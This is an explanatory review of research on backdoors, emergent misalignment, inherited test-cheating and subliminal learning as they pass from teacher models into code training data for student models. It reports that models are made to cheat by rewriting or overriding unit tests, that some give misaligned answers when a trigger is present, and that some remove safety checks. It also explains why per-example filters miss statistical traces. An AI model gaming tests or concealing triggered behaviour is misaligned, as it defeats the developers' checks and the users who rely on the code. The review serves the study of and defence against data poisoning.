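# Hidden traits and backdoors passing from a compromised teacher model into generated code data

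## How a teacher model produces code training data

A code model is a language model that writes, repairs or explains computer programs. Developers usually build one in two stages. First they train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text and source code. Then they fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, each pairing an instruction with a response to imitate. People wrote the early examples. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, traces them to code comments on GitHub and to questions and answers on StackExchange, and names Code-Alpaca as the first code dataset that a language model expanded from a few seed examples. In *OpenCodeInstruct*, Ahmad, Ficek and colleagues (2025) count 20,000 examples in Code-Alpaca and 5 million in the dataset they built at NVIDIA. They say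 developers turned to generated examples because human annotation, though it gives good data, is too expensive for most.

The teacher is the model that writes the training data (or, in one variant, only scores it), and the student is the model that learns from it. The two may be built from the same base model, meaning the same starting weights, or from unrelated ones. A trait is any lasting disposition of a model, such as a preference or a tendency to give harmful answers. A backdoor is a trait that affects behaviour only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd word or a set phrase. Developers choose a teacher for its skill and often know much less about its traits. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* that public model-sharing platforms make it easy for an attacker to pass on a tampered model.

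Developers routinely train coding models on the output of a teacher model. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter coding model whose developers used their own larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, to clean up web pages, write questions and answers, and work through programming tasks step by step. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI trained Qwen 3-32B on the output of another developer's models, GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6, and released more than 200,000 of the generated examples. Because such datasets are reused, a teacher's output can also reach students whose developers never ran the teacher. For example, *Beyond Prompt Count* (2026) lists OpenCodeInstruct as part of a mixture of public code datasets.

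### From task to training example

In the NVIDIA pipeline, a model could have come up with a task such as writing a Python function that looks up a customer's record by name. Ahmad and colleagues started with 1.43 million instructions that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had written around real Python functions, plus 25,443 questions from competitive programming sites. They had a model mutate and recombine these into nearly 9 million new instructions, then removed any that contained Python code or overlapped with standard benchmarks, which left about 5 million.

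The teacher, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then writes a solution to each problem. For the customer function, it might paste the name straight into the text of a database query. The function would work, but anyone who typed a fragment of query language instead of a name could make the database do something else. Programmers call this weakness SQL injection. The checks that follow determine whether this example reaches the student.

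A keyword filter searches for specific strings. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) gives typical rules from a pipeline with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. The pipeline drops any prompt that shares a 14-gram (14 consecutive words or tokens) with the benchmark, any response that contains Chinese characters, and any response that reveals which model wrote it. The customer function contains none of these, so the filter keeps it.

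Static analysis examines code without running it. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) checks training data with the static analysis tool Semgrep, which compares source code with patterns of known unsafe practice. A rule about queries built from user input would flag the function, but Semgrep would miss a flaw that no rule covers.

Unit tests run the code and compare its output with an expected value. Ahmad and colleagues generated ten tests for each solution. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) describes a more elaborate pipeline. The model writes three solutions, each with its own tests, and the pipeline runs them in isolated containers and keeps the first solution that passes all its tests. If none passes, the pipeline discards the problem as well. The customer function passes as long as every test supplies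 an ordinary name.

The remaining check is a judge, a language model prompted to grade the solution. NVIDIA's judge scores the code on whether it meets the requirements, has correct logic and handles edge cases. The judge may or may not treat a hostile input as an edge case.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct produced the tests and the grades as well as the solutions. Ahmad and colleagues found that many solutions passed every test and that the grades ran high, which they attribute to self-consistency bias, a model's tendency to rate its own answers as correct. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) likewise uses a single model, DeepSeek-V3, for every step by default. This is probably a tolerable weakness when the goal is to catch accidental mistakes. It looks worse with a compromised teacher, since the suspect model would write the tests and grade its own solutions.

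OpenCodeInstruct also keeps examples that fail their tests, includes test results and grades, and lets whoever trains the student choose which examples to use. The choice makes surprisingly little difference to the student's skill. Ahmad and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on different selections of 500,000 examples and tested it on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. The student scored 82.9% with a random selection, 83.1% with examples that passed all their tests, 84.8% with examples that had the top grade, and 80.0% with examples that failed every test.

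Much current training data records tasks longer than writing a single function. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits a repository over many steps, and the log of these steps, called a trajectory, becomes the training example. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 155,144 such trajectories from one public corpus, reports that developers of open agents commonly keep a trajectory if its final patch passes the tests. The student model therefore learns to imitate every step of a trajectory when the tests have checked only the patch.

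Shen and colleagues did not use tests. In their pipeline, the teacher changes a codebase, writes a description of the change, and then tries to reproduce it from the description alone. The pipeline checks the result by measuring the share of lines in the first patch that recur in the second. Students trained on examples where that share was zero did about as well on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, as those trained on examples where every line recurred. This held at every training set size compared, up to 7,400 examples. On this evidence, a developer who cares only about benchmark scores has little reason to use strict verification, whatever its effect on safety.

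### What the student sees in each kind of distillation

Distillation means training a student model on a teacher model's knowledge. Its three main forms differ in how much information about the teacher the student receives. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) defines a loss for each form, which is the quantity that training reduces. Below, $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ of a text, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher assign.

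Sequence distillation trains the student on text sampled from the teacher, as the pipeline above does. With $D$ for the examples that survive the checks, the loss is

$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_i \log p_S(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big].$$

The training loss falls as the student gives more probability to the tokens the teacher produced. The student receives only those tokens, without the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave a 60% chance to the variable name "row" and 40% to "record", any one text contains only the name that was chosen, but the preference still shows in the counts over thousands of texts.

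Logit distillation hands over the probabilities themselves. At each position the student has to match the teacher's whole distribution over the vocabulary $V$:

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_T}\Big[\sum_i \sum_{v \in V} p_T(v \mid x_{<i}) \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x_{<i})}{p_S(v \mid x_{<i})}\Big].$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. The student is now trained on the 60 and the 40, along with small probabilities for tokens that never appear in the text. This method requires access to the teacher's logits, the raw scores from which its probabilities are computed. De Muri and colleagues therefore call it grey-box, in contrast to black-box training on text alone.

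On-policy distillation reverses the division of labour. The student writes the response and the teacher only scores it:

$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_S}\Big[\sum_i \log p_S(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \log p_T(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big].$$

The student trains on its own text, with one number from the teacher for each token. Roughly, training moves the student's probability for each token toward the teacher's. The training data contains no responses written by the teacher. *Motif 3* (2026) reports merging seven specialist teachers into one general model this way.

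*SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to coding agents, with a 27-billion-parameter teacher scoring a 9-billion-parameter student as the student worked in real repositories. The student's success rate on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to the one above, rose from 35.9% to 37.9% with one score per token, and to 39.4% when the teacher scored several candidate tokens at each position. Training on the teacher's own trajectories lowered the rate to 34.5%. That data included the teacher's failed attempts, so a filtered set might well have done better.

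Training with any of these losses can update the student's weights in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small addition to it, which *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) writes as $W = W_0 + \tilde{\alpha}BA$. $\tilde{\alpha}$ is a scaling factor, and $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the shorter dimension of $B$ and $A$) of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

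Researchers disagree about how closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several comparisons in which LoRA performs worse, usually by a little. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that fine-tuning data holds far too little information to need all the weights. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing that work, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, reports that LoRA with the right settings matches full fine-tuning while using about 67% of the compute. The difference matters when interpreting experiments on hidden traits, because Askin and colleagues trained LoRA additions, whereas Shen and colleagues, building a model for release, fine-tuned every weight.

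### Measuring a backdoor

Two rates measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model shows the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it does. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a low false trigger rate. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) uses the same two rates for models that describe code, where the target is an output the attacker chooses.

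De Muri and colleagues tested how often six backdoored versions of Llama 2 complied with 300 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, both with and without the trigger. One version complied with 93.3% of the requests when the trigger was present and 12.7% when it was absent. Another complied with only 36.7% with the trigger and 5.3% without it. The unmodified model complied with about 1%. The first backdoor is much stronger, but a developer sampling answers from that model would also be much more likely to notice something wrong.

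A raised false trigger rate may mean only that the student has lost some of its safety training. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026), which calls this rate Clean ASR and the rate on triggered prompts Trigger ASR, stresses that the "clean" prompts are still harmful requests, just without the trigger. The evidence for a backdoor is how far Trigger ASR exceeds Clean ASR.

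### Three routes to the student

A compromised teacher could pass on a trait through a visible flaw in the code, like the unsafe query in the customer function. The student learns to write such code, and experiments on insecure-code fine-tuning show that it sometimes also picks up harmful behaviour well beyond programming.

A backdoor can also reach the student through the prompts. If some of them contain the trigger, the backdoored teacher writes its target behaviour into the dataset beside the trigger, and the student can learn the pairing. Transfer by this route depends heavily on trigger exposure, the share of distillation prompts that contain the trigger. According to *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), this is because a broad property shifts the teacher's output at many positions, whereas a narrow conditional one leaves it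 unchanged wherever the trigger is absent.

Broad properties create the third route, a statistical trace in code that is clean by any ordinary standard. In this process, called subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait.

The four kinds of check bear on these routes very unevenly.

| Check | Flaw visible in the code | Triggered prompt answered by the teacher | Statistical trace in clean code |
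|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Only if the flaw has a telltale string | Yes, if the developer knows the trigger or lists a string from the response | No |
| Static analysis | Yes, where a rule exists | Only if the response contains unsafe code that a rule covers | No |
| Unit tests | Only if the flaw changes a tested output | Only if the response fails a test | No |
| Judge model | Yes, if the judge recognises the flaw | Yes, if the response looks wrong for the prompt | No |

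The last column follows from how the checks work. Each check examines one example at a time for faults, while the trace lies in how often the teacher chooses one acceptable option over another across the whole dataset. A filter might weaken the trace by accident if it discards examples that carry much of it, but it cannot identify those examples.

All four checks also work on text. In logit distillation, the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities, so a developer who removes every suspect response still passes on the probabilities attached to the rest. In on-policy distillation, the only text to check is the student's own.

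## What a student learns from visibly flawed code

A student trained on enough code like the customer function will learn to write unsafe queries. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and it also began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers now use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples.

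### The insecure-code experiment

The training set pairs 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contain a security vulnerability. The user never asks for a vulnerability, and the answer never mentions one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and traced the examples to earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). The matching test tasks mostly involve web applications built with Flask, a Python framework, according to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025).

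Betley and colleagues then asked the model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had a second model grade the answers. About 20% of the answers were misaligned. That figure comes from eight questions that the experimenters chose afterwards because the answers were interesting, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The rate also depends heavily on wording. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues restate the original experiment's finding that it rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task.

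Two control datasets narrow down the cause. The first, called "secure", keeps the requests but replaces the answers with safe code. The second, called "educational-insecure", keeps the vulnerable answers but has the user ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the standard questions.

The secure control shows that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect, and the educational control rules out vulnerable code as a sufficient cause, since its answers are the same as those in the insecure set. The insecure set differs because the assistant gives vulnerable code to someone who wanted working code, without disclosing the vulnerability. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational answers do no harm because a model can explain them without assuming malicious intent.

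Later work found some misalignment in the educational control. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational set and put the test questions inside a similar classroom request. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never when asked the same questions plainly. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o trained on the educational set reached only 0.3%. So giving a good reason for the vulnerable code removes most of the effect, but at least one model still shows some of it when prompts resemble the training data.

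### Misalignment that appears only with a trigger

Betley and colleagues also trained a backdoored variant on data in which the answers were insecure only when the prompt contained a trigger. The resulting model was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a developer who tested it with ordinary questions would have missed the misalignment.

That variant mixed good and bad examples, and the contrast might have taught the model when to behave badly. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) removed the good examples and used bad medical advice instead of code. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to put the response between a start tag and an end tag, and every response was harmful. Three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to 12.2–22.8% of test questions that included the instruction and to 0.0–1.0%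 of those without it. Without any trigger in training, the rates were 9.5–23.5%.

The trigger still worked when reworded, but less often. In one Qwen model, two rewordings of the instruction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21.8% to 11.2% and 10.0%, still far above the rate without the instruction. Misalignment depended less on the trigger for bad financial advice, where 6–16% of answers were misaligned even without it. These results suggest that a backdoor can form by accident when flawed examples share some feature of wording or format.

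This is likely to happen with code, because coding prompts look so unlike ordinary conversation. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of the insecure set and harmless chat data. On plain questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the question) required answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. GPT-4.1 reached 31.2% under the same conditions. Some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code.

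Further training on good data removes most of the problem. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% on their questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples. It still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding system prompt, about ten times the rate without that prompt.

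In *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua and colleagues extended the work on triggers to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to Wang and colleagues, that work found that the written steps sometimes reveal the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Chua and colleagues found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% after training it on bad medical advice.

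### Weak and null results on open models

Other models besides Qwen3-32B also showed null results. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on the secure and insecure sets, using LoRA and two random seeds. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as one about being betrayed by a trusted person. For that opening, DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

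Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned only if it scored significantly worse after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code, which separates the effect from the general degradation that fine-tuning causes. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest models, met that standard with both seeds. Three other models met it with one seed, and the rest with neither. Effect size correlated with parameter count (r = 0.67). GPT-4o, which they also retrained, showed the effect clearly.

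In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Costa and Vicente confirm the effect in four large models. They scored answers to the original eight questions from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
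| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

For the Qwen models, the secure column is the better baseline. About a third of the drop in Qwen3-235B also appears after training on safe code, so comparing with the untouched model would overstate the effect of the vulnerabilities.

Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The original experiment found a marked effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which is much smaller than the two consistent cases. Flawed code also seems to cause misalignment less readily than other kinds of bad data. Bad medical advice misaligned all 12 of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it, though their test was easier to fail because some of its sentences also concern safety and harm. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment in GPT-4o once 75% of a code dataset was insecure, whereas with health advice, 25% bad data was enough to cause misalignment.

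Misalignment also depends on how long the student trains. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. That conclusion is too strong for a developer who does not know the data is flawed, because a student stopped early still writes insecure code, and the plain questions may not reveal any remaining misalignment.

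### A persona, or the loss of safety training

The leading explanation for why vulnerable code would affect an answer about making money is that training strengthens a character the model can already imitate. Wang and colleagues looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.

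Researchers compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data and selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They then used each as a steering vector, adding its direction to the model's activations to see how the answers changed. The most effective feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed them.

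Their explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to slip a vulnerability into someone's code, so strengthening that character makes the training answers more probable and lowers the loss. This also strengthens the character's other habits. The explanation fits the educational control, since a helpful person would also write vulnerable code for a security class.

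*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and retrieved stories about villains and domination.

The rival explanation is that training on insecure code weakens the effects of earlier safety training, so the behavior the model had before that training returns. Giordani (2025) argues for this in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* by comparing three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the version trained as an assistant, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. He measured the probability each version assigned to a harmful reply about wanting to kill people. The assistant assigned it a low probability,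 while the other two assigned it similar, much higher probabilities.

Giordani also compared gradients, the changes each training example would make to the model's weights. Gradients from the insecure and educational sets pointed in unrelated or opposite directions, although the answers in the two sets are identical. The opposition may be partly an artefact, because Giordani first subtracted the mean gradient. If that mean covers both sets, subtracting it is enough to make two distinct groups look opposed. The result still shows that the request changes what the model learns from the same code.

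If the loss of safety training were the whole cause, a model that never had any should not become misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-4o trained to be helpful but never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. With one seed, Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect in three models, two of which were pretrained models with no assistant training. Both results favour the persona explanation.

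Some evidence supports erosion. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment scores lost more alignment (r = −0.60), though they caution that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features weaken during harmful fine-tuning and that reactivating them realigns the model, but suppressing many of the same features in an aligned model did little to misalign it. The likeliest explanation is that a malicious persona causes most of the misalignment and that the weakening of the helpful persona makes it easier for the malicious one to emerge.

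Costa and Vicente propose that the model also loses a general ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose an extreme end of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Since secure code also produced much of the shift, this loss seems more likely to accompany emergent misalignment than to cause it.

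### From teacher to student

Emergent misalignment can create a compromised teacher. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a poor code dataset may end up with a misaligned model, test it on plain questions, see no sign of misalignment, and use it to write training data. Askin and colleagues made their misaligned teachers by this kind of narrow fine-tuning, on bad advice instead of code, before testing whether the trait passed through harmless data.

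The student can become misaligned too. If a teacher's insecure code passes the checks, the student's training set starts to resemble the one that Betley and colleagues built, in which ordinary requests are answered with working code that contains undisclosed vulnerabilities. The share of flawed examples would usually be far below 100%, so the mixing experiments are the closest evidence. They suggest that the student would probably pass a standard set of questions and show any misalignment on prompts that look like code, which make up most of a coding model's work. Askin and colleagues found a related pattern without using code, in which misalignment spread more readily to requests for the same kind of work, such as giving advice, than to requests on the same topic.

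The effect of flawed code may depend on who wrote it. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written in real projects. In the runs that left the model coherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. Human programmers usually introduce vulnerabilities by mistake, and a mistake is weak evidence of malice, which could explain the difference. The datasets also differed in other ways. The human functions came without their surrounding code, and GPT-4o wrote the requests for them afterwards.

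Another possibility is that the student learns misalignment from its teacher's text. Wang and colleagues note that earlier experiments used answers from a language model prompted to give bad ones, so the student might have been learning that model's temporary misalignment. To test whether such text is necessary, they trained OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding bad answers produced misalignment in many of the domains they tried, so a teacher's text is not required, though it could still add to the effect.

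### Cheating that a teacher passes on

The insecure-code experiments start from a deliberately flawed dataset. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how flawed examples can also come from an ordinary teacher and pass an ordinary filter.

Khalifa and colleagues use an arithmetic puzzle presented as a small software project. The model has to combine some given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5, 7 and a target of 26, for example, 3 × 7 + 5 works. One file holds the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and another holds the test. The model can rewrite both, so it can cheat by changing the target or by making the test always pass. The proxy reward, $R_{\text{proxy}}$, is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward, $R_{\text{true}}$, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A model has cheated when $R_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $R_{\text{true}} = 0$.

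The teacher was OpenAI's o4-mini, which nobody had tampered with. It wrote about 16,000 solutions and occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues then applied the usual filter and kept every solution that passed its test. Of the 15,599 that remained, fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) were cheats. The filter could not remove them because the model had cheated by making the test pass.

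After fine-tuning on this data, the students cheated at a rate of nearly zero. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them with reinforcement learning on new puzzles, using the proxy reward plus a small reward for correct formatting. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80–90% of attempts at their peak during this training, and in over 96% in the final evaluation. When the same reinforcement learning was applied to eight models without the teacher's examples, only two learned to cheat, and these two Qwen models were not among them.

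Khalifa and colleagues linked the result to the cheats by removing them from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fine-tuning data and repeating the reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, the best result of any version they tried. The kind of cheating also suggests that the student learned it from the teacher's examples. The student trained on the cheats nearly always overrode the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that discovered cheating during reinforcement learning changed the target instead.

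Not every student was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues then trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. This time, Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate reached about 80% at every level, though more slowly at 5%. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with 5% cheats and around 45–52% with 10% or 20%. No single share of cheats therefore marks the limit of safety for every model, and 1.2% is better read as enough for some models than as a general threshold.

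The cheating also spread to other programming tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models HumanEval problems with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden, and used a monitoring model to look for solutions that copied the expected outputs into the code. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% in the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 41% after both training stages, and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Copying outputs is a different trick from disabling a test, so the students had learned something more general than the teacher's method. The monitor agreed only moderately to substantially with human judges, so the direction of the change is more certain than the exact percentages. The pattern was similar on harder LeetCode problems, but the rates were lower.

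It is less clear whether this kind of cheating leads to emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that tampered with or gamed its unit tests. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment questions, but it more often confidently answered questions that required tools it did not have, and more often removed safety checks that blocked a goal.

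## How clean-looking data can carry a trait

Data that causes subliminal learning contains nothing like the signs a careful reader could find in the previous section's data, such as a vulnerability or an overridden test. Most experiments on subliminal learning use lists of numbers, because such lists leave little room for a flaw or an opinion.

### The number experiment

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and most later work repeats their procedure. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes it step by step. The teacher is an ordinary chat model with a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The experimenters ask it to do something unrelated, such as continue the sequence 378, 232, 489, 550 with more three-digit numbers. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.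 Then they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining examples, without the cat prompt, and ask it in many wordings to name its favourite animal.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The teacher wrote 15,000 responses, of which 14,853 passed the filter, and the student trained on up to 10,000 of those. After training, the student named cats in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a control student trained on numbers that the model wrote without the cat prompt. The preference therefore came from the teacher's prompt, not from fine-tuning on numbers in general.

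A stricter filter does not stop the trait from passing to the student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) added a judge model with instructions to reject any sequence that might allude to cats. The examples in the instructions included 9 (for nine lives), 18 (for the hours a cat sleeps) and 99 97 116 (ASCII for "cat"). Over six runs, students trained on the filtered numbers still chose cats 67.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.0% for the original model.

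Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the original study also searched the data for the trait and did not find it, either with an outside judge or by showing a model many examples in its prompt. They report that shuffling the numbers within each response destroys the effect. If a cat-loving teacher only wrote more nines, shuffling would not remove them, so the trace must depend on the order of the numbers.

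The effect is strong in some settings and absent in others, and a good explanation has to account for both. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) tested prompted teachers on four open models and found meaningful transfer only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Even in that model, Nief and colleagues report, the original study found transfer for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

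### Why matching one answer can change another

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for the effect, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate. It concerns a student that starts at exactly the weights the teacher had before it acquired its trait. Call those weights $\theta_0$, and call the change that gave the teacher its trait $\Delta_T$. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the model's outputs on a training input $x$, and let $J$ be the Jacobian at $\theta_0$, the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If the teacher's change is small, its effect on the outputs is approximately

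$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta_T) - f(x;\theta_0) \approx J\Delta_T.$$

The student's loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_0+\Delta_T)\rVert^2.$$

At the starting weights, the gradient of this loss is approximately $-J^\top J\Delta_T$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student by

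$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta_T.$$

The inner product of two changes is positive when they point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones. Here it is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

because a squared length cannot be negative. Whatever the training input is, a small enough step never takes the student in a direction opposed to the teacher's change. The inner product is zero only if $J\Delta_T = 0$, which means that the teacher's change makes no difference to the outputs the student has to match.

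One more assumption connects this to the trait. Suppose the teacher acquired the trait through a single small gradient step on some trait loss, so that $\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\nabla L_{\text{trait}}$. The student's step then changes the same loss by about

$$\nabla L_{\text{trait}}\cdot\Delta_S = -\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S \le 0.$$

Matching the teacher on unrelated inputs therefore lowers the student's trait loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student never sees an example of the trait. The argument depends on the two models having the same starting point, because it uses the same $J$ and trait gradient for both.

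### A model with two weights

For example, a very small model might have two weights, $(w_1, w_2)$, and output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ for the input $(x_1, x_2)$. The teacher and student both start with weights $(0,0)$, and training changes the teacher's weights by $(1,2)$. The trait question is the input $(0,1)$, for which the teacher now outputs 2 and the student still outputs 0.

The student trains on a different input, $(1,1)$. The teacher's output there is $1 + 2 = 3$ and the student's is 0, so the error is 3. The step is the learning rate times the error times the input, which is $0.1 \times 3 \times (1,1) = (0.3, 0.3)$. The student's answer to the trait question rises from 0 to 0.3 because both inputs use the second weight. The inner product of the two changes is $1\times0.3 + 2\times0.3 = 0.9$, which is positive, as the derivation requires.

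If the student keeps training on this one input, its weights approach $(1.5, 1.5)$. Learning stops there because the student's output matches the teacher's output of 3, but its trait answer is 1.5 instead of the teacher's 2. Many pairs of weights give 3 on this input, and training leads the student to the pair nearest its starting weights. It would need a second, different input to recover the teacher's weights in full.

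Other training inputs don't transfer the trait. On $(1,0)$ the teacher's output is 1 and the student moves to $(0.1, 0)$. This step is in the teacher's direction, with an inner product of 0.1, but it changes only the weight that doesn't affect the trait answer, which stays at 0. On $(3,-1)$ the teacher's output is again 1 and the inner product is still 0.1, but the student moves to $(0.3,-0.1)$ and its trait answer falls to −0.1. The guarantee covers the teacher's change as a whole, not its answer to each question. The stronger result about the trait loss holds only if the whole change came from training on the trait.

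Even the general guarantee fails for a student built from a different base model. Suppose the student encodes the original training input as $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,1)$, but encodes the trait question as before. The training data is identical and the target is still 3, so the student moves to $(0.3,-0.3)$, and its trait answer falls to −0.3 instead of rising.

Real networks show the same pattern. Li and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits. Its network had ten outputs for the digits and 20 spare outputs that its training never used. They then trained a student only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise. The student classified 75.16% of real digits correctly when it started from the same weights as the teacher, but only 9.52%, about as good as guessing, when it started from different ones. It also stayed at chance level when the experimenters froze the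 layers that feed both sets of outputs, since those layers correspond to the shared second weight.

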